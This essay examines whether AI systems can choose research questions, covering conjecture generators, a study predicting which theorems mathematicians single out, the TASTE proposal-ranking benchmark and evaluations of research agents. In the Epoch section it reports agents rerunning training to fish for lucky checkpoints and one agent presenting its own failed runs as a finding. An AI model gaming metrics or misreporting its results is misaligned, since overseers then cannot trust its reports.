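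The success with Wiedijk's list shows that the features identify many of the same famous theorems in a different logic. It does not show that another community made similar choices, because the list was among the selections Gangloff had used to fit the Mathlib weights.

In ordinary research papers, the features did much worse. Gangloff tried to predict which results from about 20,000 papers appeared in the introductions. Features of the statement alone gave an AUROC of 0.529, features of the proof 0.626, and the language model 0.669. The task was harder, since it compared a paper's main theorem with its other results, and informal proofs rarely state everything they depend on.

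### Variants, definitions and open questions

Generators often produce many versions of nearly the same statement, and the fitted measure was poor at choosing among them. Gangloff had a language model write variants of 1,467 selected theorems, such as special cases, weaker versions and generalizations, and kept those that a prover could prove. With trivial variants excluded, a measure fitted to this task ranked the original first in 62 per cent of groups, against 26 per cent for a random choice.

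But most of this success came from how well the statement fitted the preceding text in the file, which someone had written to lead up to the original. Without that information, and with the trivial variants back in, the measure ranked the original first in 33 per cent of groups, compared with 21 per cent expected by chance. Gangloff also tested it on kinds of variant that were not used in fitting. It ranked the original above a weaker version or a generalization in only 55 or 56 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance. It ranked special cases above the original in 84 per cent of pairs. The measure had apparently learned how the language model wrote each kind of variant.

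The measure also failed on definitions. Mathlib's notes list 2,735 definitions as main ones, and the features available when someone writes a definition predicted these with an AUROC of only 0.609. Predicting them from later use gave 0.677, and using weights learned from theorems gave 0.522, close to chance. Gangloff also tried to predict which definitions would be among the most used two years later. Once the model had each definition's current use, its other features added nothing.

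This matters for programs such as HR and AM, which invent concepts before anyone has used them. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use, much as AM raised the worth of concepts that had proved productive. Such a measure can help a program decide which definitions to keep, but does little to help it decide what to define next.

The difficulty is greater for conjectures. The length of the proof and the chain of results it relies on were among the most informative features, and an open question has neither. With only the statement, the AUROC for marked theorems fell from 0.783 to 0.674. It stayed near 0.8 for listed and named theorems, but many of these are classical results, and Gangloff notes that people may have restated a famous theorem in the library because it was famous.

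The unselected theorems also differ from the conjectures a generator rejects. A person had found every theorem in the study useful enough to write down and prove, even if only as a step towards something else. The measure learned to distinguish main results from supporting ones, but nobody tested it on thousands of raw inequalities of the kind Graffiti's filters had to remove.

### Predicting a choice and judging it

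Gangloff's study measures what mathematicians single out, not what they ought to pursue. Gangloff points out that a well-known author's theorem may get more citations than an equally good one by someone else, that a result is usually named after whoever proved it first, and that a syllabus may include a theorem because it is easy to teach. A measure fitted to such choices may reflect these habits along with any judgment of worth.

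Some of these habits probably did little harm, because the features do not include the author's identity or the date. Combining several kinds of selection also reduces the influence of any one custom. This may be why the Mathlib weights did better than the local ones on theorems named after people, though Mathlib also provided far more examples. A fitted measure could therefore be more consistent than the people whose choices it was fitted to, but it would reproduce any bias they have in common.

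Predicting people's future choices is a harder test, and it comes closer to ranking conjectures in advance. Gangloff fitted the measure to versions of the curated lists from four past dates and ranked the theorems not yet on them. The AUROC for later additions was between 0.80 and 0.85. But many of these additions, such as Roth's theorem, had been famous for decades, so the test mostly showed how well the measure predicted which well-known theorems the curators would add next.

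A second test used numbered citations, such as a later paper's reference to "Theorem 3.2" of an earlier one, to see which results other researchers had picked out. The features gave an AUROC of 0.569, the language model 0.591, and the two together 0.601. Two simple signs from the authors did better, with 0.625: whether they stated the result in the introduction, and whether they called it a theorem or something lesser. This may partly be because the introduction guides readers to the results they later cite.

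Whether better predictions would amount to better judgment depends on what makes a problem worth pursuing. If Larson and Van Cleemput are right that only the people who do and use mathematics can determine the value of mathematical research, an accurate prediction of mathematicians' considered opinions is as close to a judgment of worth as anyone can get. The measure would still have to predict those considered opinions rather than first impressions. A measure fitted to Lenat's first opinion of numbers with unusually many divisors, for example, would have led a program to discard a concept that he later studied himself.

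Khosrowi's objection to moving from prediction to recommendation applies here too, because a measure trained on past selections provides no independent standard for judging them. Tsoukalas and colleagues' list of textbook concepts has the same limitation. Learning a standard for choosing problems would require a record of what followed from each choice, including problems that people worked on for years and later regretted choosing. Mathlib is a poor source for this because a theorem enters it only after somebody has proved it.

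## What this implies for AI systems that choose research questions

The claim that AI can choose research questions could mean any of four things: that a system can propose candidate questions, rank proposals that somebody gives it, commit money and computing time to some of them, or revise its plans once results arrive. The conjecture generators proposed many candidates, and Graffiti's filters and TxGraffiti's touch numbers did some ranking. None of them had resources to allocate beyond its own running time. AM came closest to revising its plans, because it adjusted its own scores as it ran.

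### What carries over from the conjecture generators

Producing candidate questions is still easier than choosing among them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its employees, working with those models, now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Wang's 1958 printout likewise gave him more candidates than he could pursue.

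People also still shape the output through their inputs. Someone who asks a language model how to make safety tests harder to cheat has already chosen a target, much as DeLaVina did when she asked for lower bounds on the bipartite number.

Graffiti.pc produced a conjecture that Fajtlowicz had already proved, and it could not detect this. A language model, by contrast, has learned from much of the published literature, including its open problems and the reasons people give for caring about them. People wrote that literature, but nobody has to enter its contents into the model by hand.

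The quick tests used to filter conjectures don't work for proposed experiments. Graffiti.pc could check a bound against about 40,000 graphs and reject it if it failed on one. There is no such table of values for judging a proposal to study whether a training method makes language models more honest. The Dalmatian rule has no counterpart either, because nobody can compute in advance how much an experiment would add to earlier results. Someone has to run it, and its value may become clear only years later. Success at filtering inequalities is therefore weak evidence that a program could filter experiments. The old programs' lack of knowledge of the literature is also weak evidence about current models.

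### Ranking proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how well language models rank AI safety research proposals. They started from 93 proposals by full-time researchers. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some of their own, for a total of 67. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, more than 5,000 in all. Several rounds of selection, mostly by the same model, left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. That is about 2.5 per cent, close to the 3 per cent that Graffiti's early filters kept in DeLaVina's larger rerun.

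Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience then scored the remaining questions from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. Afterwards they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two questions matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

Before the discussions, the preferences matched 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, the figure was 68 per cent. Most of this rise came from leaving out the less confident judgments. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49 per cent, slightly lower than before. Among confident judgments alone, it rose from 59 to 68 per cent. Researchers who still felt sure after discussing a proposal were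 therefore worth listening to, but confident judgments made up only 65 of the 353 that Baig and colleagues could compare.

Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreement. In 37 per cent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal or did not know of earlier work, the text confused both of them, or it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question. More careful reading or clearer writing might have fixed these problems. In another 44 per cent, the disagreement was closer to what people mean by taste, because the researchers expected different experimental results or gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

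The low agreement does not show that experts cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one, because Opus 4.6 had already removed nearly all of the 5,000 proposals and the researchers were comparing only those it had judged good. DeLaVina and Fajtlowicz were in a similar position when they read only the conjectures that passed Graffiti's filters.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The models scored between about 41 and 60 per cent, and the best, Claude Fable 5, was only narrowly above chance. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent.

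Fable 5 scored 48 per cent with little reasoning and 60 per cent at maximum effort. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both formats the researchers tried. This suggests that the ability may grow, but the gain is about 11 pairs. The benchmark also predates Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the models' errors came from judging proposals by how well they answered the question that prompted them. This habit is useful elsewhere, but it makes a model a poor judge of whether the question was the right one to ask. The models, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on fit with the question. Even so, when both proposals in a pair came from the same question, the models' explanations suggested that fit had driven 42 per cent of their predictions. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points, although there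 were only 18 such pairs.

Examples of earlier judgments helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. Knowing those preferences may help predict the researcher's next answer, but it is not a reason to prefer the proposal.

TastyBench, an earlier benchmark from 2025 that Baig and colleagues mention, used citations in place of expert opinion. Its developers took 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning to improve language models and ranked them by how fast they had gathered citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared short descriptions of the papers' main ideas two at a time, and were about equally bad at reproducing the citation ranking. The developers had no human scores for comparison. Citation counts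 also depend on timing and on who wrote the paper, which the descriptions did not reveal, so even a perfect judge of ideas might have done poorly.

### When people carried out the ideas

Anthropic explains in a post about TASTE that human judgment has to serve as the correct answer on tasks this hard to verify. For research proposals, the one alternative is to do the research, which takes a lot of resources.

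In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had specialists in language technology judge ideas without knowing whether an expert or a language model had written them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system produced 4,000 seed ideas for each topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament that paired ideas with similar records. Judged on proposals alone, the system chose well. Reviewers gave its ideas an average novelty score of 5.64, compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas.

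In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers then recruited 43 experts to carry out the ideas, randomly assigning them 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The experts spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one, or roughly 4,400 hours in total. A group of 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures. The experts had changed only details of the experiments, about three per project, and not the proposed methods. They spent 17 per cent less time on the AI ideas, perhaps because those ideas were simpler or the experts put less effort into them, so the ideas themselves may not explain the whole difference.

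The system dates from 2024, and current models may propose better ideas, so the result is more informative about the reviewers. When they read the proposals, they preferred a set of ideas that turned out to be no better than the other set, and perhaps worse. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* quotes the researchers' explanation that reviewers of a finished project consider what happened in the experiments, while reviewers of a proposal often have to speculate.

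This limits what a high score on TASTE would prove, because the researchers who supplied its answers were also judging proposals that nobody had carried out. A model that matched their answers perfectly might have the same weakness for ideas that sound new. The 4,400 hours are also why nobody has built a large benchmark from outcomes. At that rate, carrying out the 50 proposals in TASTE would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

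### Committing resources and changing course

In most reported cases, people still decide how much to spend. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, and that by OpenAI's count, agents now complete without help 46 per cent of research tasks that last two to four hours. Agents increasingly make the decisions within such a budget.

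Anthropic compared models with its own researchers on choosing the next step in the middle of an investigation. It searched real sessions from early 2026, in which the researchers worked with Claude on questions such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic charted seven other models, including Opus 4.7, but gives figures only for these two.

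It is easier for a model to improve on a researcher's move at moments chosen because the researcher went wrong than at moments in general. Anthropic acknowledges this and describes in a footnote a second test, on 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong. In that test, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

The two figures allow a rough calculation. If a fraction p of all moments are ones at which the researcher is about to go astray, and the 20 per cent holds for Mythos Preview, the model wins a share

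0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of them. This exceeds one half only when p is above about 0.68. On these numbers, handing every decision to the model would improve matters only for a researcher who was wrong about two times in three. Consulting it might help anyone, provided they could tell when to take its advice. The comparison over time is sounder than the comparison with people, because all the models faced the same 129 moments, and Mythos Preview won about 17 more of them than Opus 4.5 did.

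*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much longer project set by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a method for training language models. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement, after Epoch adjusted for Sol's slower training and excluded gains from outside the rules, while Fable 5 achieved none. Sol seems to have made its gains by copying older methods.

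How the agents used their budget is as informative as their scores. When their ideas stalled, both reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person directing the project might have dropped the idea and tried another. But the agents' instructions were to beat a baseline, so the reruns may be better evidence of what they were trying to achieve than of whether they recognized a dead end.

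A newer model, Fable 5.1, made the opposite mistake by abandoning a method that works. It had probably encountered the SDPO paper in training and began to implement the method, but gave up after several experiments produced poor results. The fault must have been in the implementation or the experiments. To revise an agenda well, a researcher has to distinguish a bad idea from a bad test of a good one. Conjecture generators hardly face this problem, because a counterexample refutes a conjecture no matter how someone found it.

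GPT-6 Astra had the same difficulty in a different test by Epoch, based on the organisation's own work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models received 11 tasks in five areas, one of which was research design. Each had roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

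Fable 5.1 and Astra led that round by meeting 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. The score does not show that models are better at some parts of research than others. Hong and colleagues found that models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of general capabilities. All the tasks came from one organisation, but Epoch judged the work by the standards it sets for its own staff.

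### What the proofs of 2026 show

The same models are very good at solving problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and has helped to solve long-open problems. Earlier in 2026, another OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

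A problem becomes famous because many people have decided that it matters, so solving one doesn't show whether a system could have picked it out beforehand. The same is true of smaller cases, such as the Graffiti.pc conjecture that OpenAI Codex helped to refute.

Solving a hard problem does involve choosing questions. Finding a long proof requires deciding which intermediate statements to try, which special cases to examine and when to give up on an approach. A system that completes such a proof must have made some of these decisions well, so the proofs are good evidence of taste in this sense, and Graffiti never did anything comparable. But the main problem gives the system a way to judge smaller ones, since an intermediate statement is worth proving if it helps solve the main problem. Similarly, Sims and Bresina's program found Conway's multiplication after they had told it what the operation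 was for.

Better provers reduce the need to filter conjectures before trying to settle them, but a mathematician would still have to decide which answers to read, and proofs can accumulate as fast as Wang's theorems did. The difficulty of a conjecture for a prover provides a test of non-triviality that Graffiti lacked, but some hard conjectures aren't worth working on.

Cases in which a system chose the main question are harder to find. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, gave Fable 5.2 an open-ended request to do original academic research. Mowshowitz, who describes the request, calls the result interesting and useful. If Mollick left the topic open, the model chose a question that at least two informed readers found worthwhile. Like the refactorable numbers, this is a single striking example, and it doesn't show how often the system would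 do as well.

Anthropic's largest example falls just short. In April 2026 the company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered, (S − W)/(C − W), where W is the weak supervisor's score, C is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers, and S is the strong model's score under weak supervision. Two researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 of computing.

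The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents were much better than the researchers at raising the score. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys, so the score was an imperfect guide to what Anthropic wanted. A researcher could notice that and change the measure, as Larson and Van Cleemput did when they removed the digit count from their program's vocabulary.

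### Who made the choices in the AI Scientist

The AI Scientist is designed to automate the whole research process. It proposes ideas in machine learning, writes code, runs experiments, and writes and reviews a paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the original version, which its developers tested on diffusion models (used to generate images), language models, and "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes two modes of the current system: a focused mode, in which people provide a topic and a template of working code, and an open-ended mode, in which the system searches more widely without a template.

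The six choice points that decided which conjectures reached mathematicians have close counterparts here.

| Choice point | Focused mode | Open-ended mode |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The literature the language model learned from, and the developers' code | The literature the language model learned from |
| Examples on which to test ideas | Developers set them up in the template; the system designs the experiments | The system |
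| Target | Developers choose the topic | The system, within the field its developers built it for |
| Filter | The system reviews its own work, under instructions that people wrote | The same |
| Which results deserve attention | Developers, and reviewers when someone submits a paper | The same |
| Standard of success | Developers chose peer review | The same |

In the open-ended mode, the system chooses its own target, whereas a person usually chose it for Graffiti and TxGraffiti. It is unclear whether the system chooses good targets. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, but the workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions, so an ordinary paper would probably have passed too. Reviewers also do not see what else the system could have investigated with the same computing time, so a competent answer to a minor question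 can satisfy them.

Letting the system review its own work is an even weaker check. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares several research agents and concludes that one automated reviewer cannot be trusted on its own. Reviews that also considered the material behind each paper exposed three kinds of failure. The paper also finds that computing power was not the main limit on the agents. More computing power would let the AI Scientist try more ideas, but if its reviewer cannot identify which ones worked, it would mostly produce more results of unknown value.

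### Whether taste is just another ability

Anthropic says that people are still better at research taste, which includes judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It also gives reasons why this may not last. Language models once couldn't explain why a joke is funny or solve linguistic riddles, and they learned to do both. Taste could improve in the same way, and the rise from 51 to 64 per cent in choosing next steps may be an early sign.

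Human judgments of research ideas are unreliable, which strengthens the case for automation. Safety researchers who read the same proposals agreed barely more often than chance, and the reviewers in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study preferred ideas that did not hold up. To replace judgments like these, a system may only need to cost less and be no worse. It can also make up for mediocre taste by trying many more ideas where each attempt takes few resources.

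Most decisions in research are also small. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, a system that reliably chose the next small step would make most of the decisions people attribute to taste, without deciding what matters in a field.

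However, nearly every success so far has come after people fixed a goal and a way to measure it. Models that solve problems at the limits of human ability scored close to chance on TASTE, which suggests that being able to solve problems does not by itself make them good at judging proposals. When Epoch's agents had more freedom, they used it to produce a better number or misread their own mistakes. When the researcher already had a good plan, the models' suggestions were usually worse.

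Choosing problems may also improve more slowly than solving them, because feedback on choices can take much longer. A prover can attempt a million theorems and learn whether each proof was correct. An agent that chooses the next step in debugging learns within minutes whether it helped. Someone who chooses a research programme may wait years to learn whether it worked, and never learns what the rejected programmes would have produced. Training a model on researchers' opinions avoids the wait, but the model would learn to agree with judgments of untested ideas that are often wrong. Simulations or small pilot studies might give faster feedback, if their results predict those of the full projects. Those predictions can fail, as when the method from Anthropic's agents did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

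Forecasts of automated AI research depend on whether AI acquires research taste, though not all give taste the same role. The scenario AI 2027 treats it as skill in selecting experiments. It predicts that without better selection, automated research would soon run into sharply diminishing returns, because the speed of computers and experiments is limited. Its forecast therefore depends a good deal on whether AI comes to select experiments better than any person.

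Anthropic argues that research would speed up considerably even if AI never acquired good taste. It puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work, with AI increasingly handling the rest. The calculation uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the part of a process that does not get faster limits the whole. If people spend a share s of their time setting directions and AI makes everything else k times faster, the overall speed-up is

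1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

With s at 5 per cent and k at 10, research goes about 7 times as fast. However large k becomes, research can never go more than 20 times as fast, because the 5 per cent still takes as long as before.

The formula treats setting directions as a fixed amount of work, which seems doubtful. A group that gets ten times as many results has more to interpret and more possible next projects to compare, as Anthropic's surplus of ideas suggests. The formula also counts experiments whether or not they were worth running. Suppose a laboratory runs ten times as many experiments, but the share it learns anything from falls from one in five to one in fifty. It would learn no more than before and spend much more on computing.
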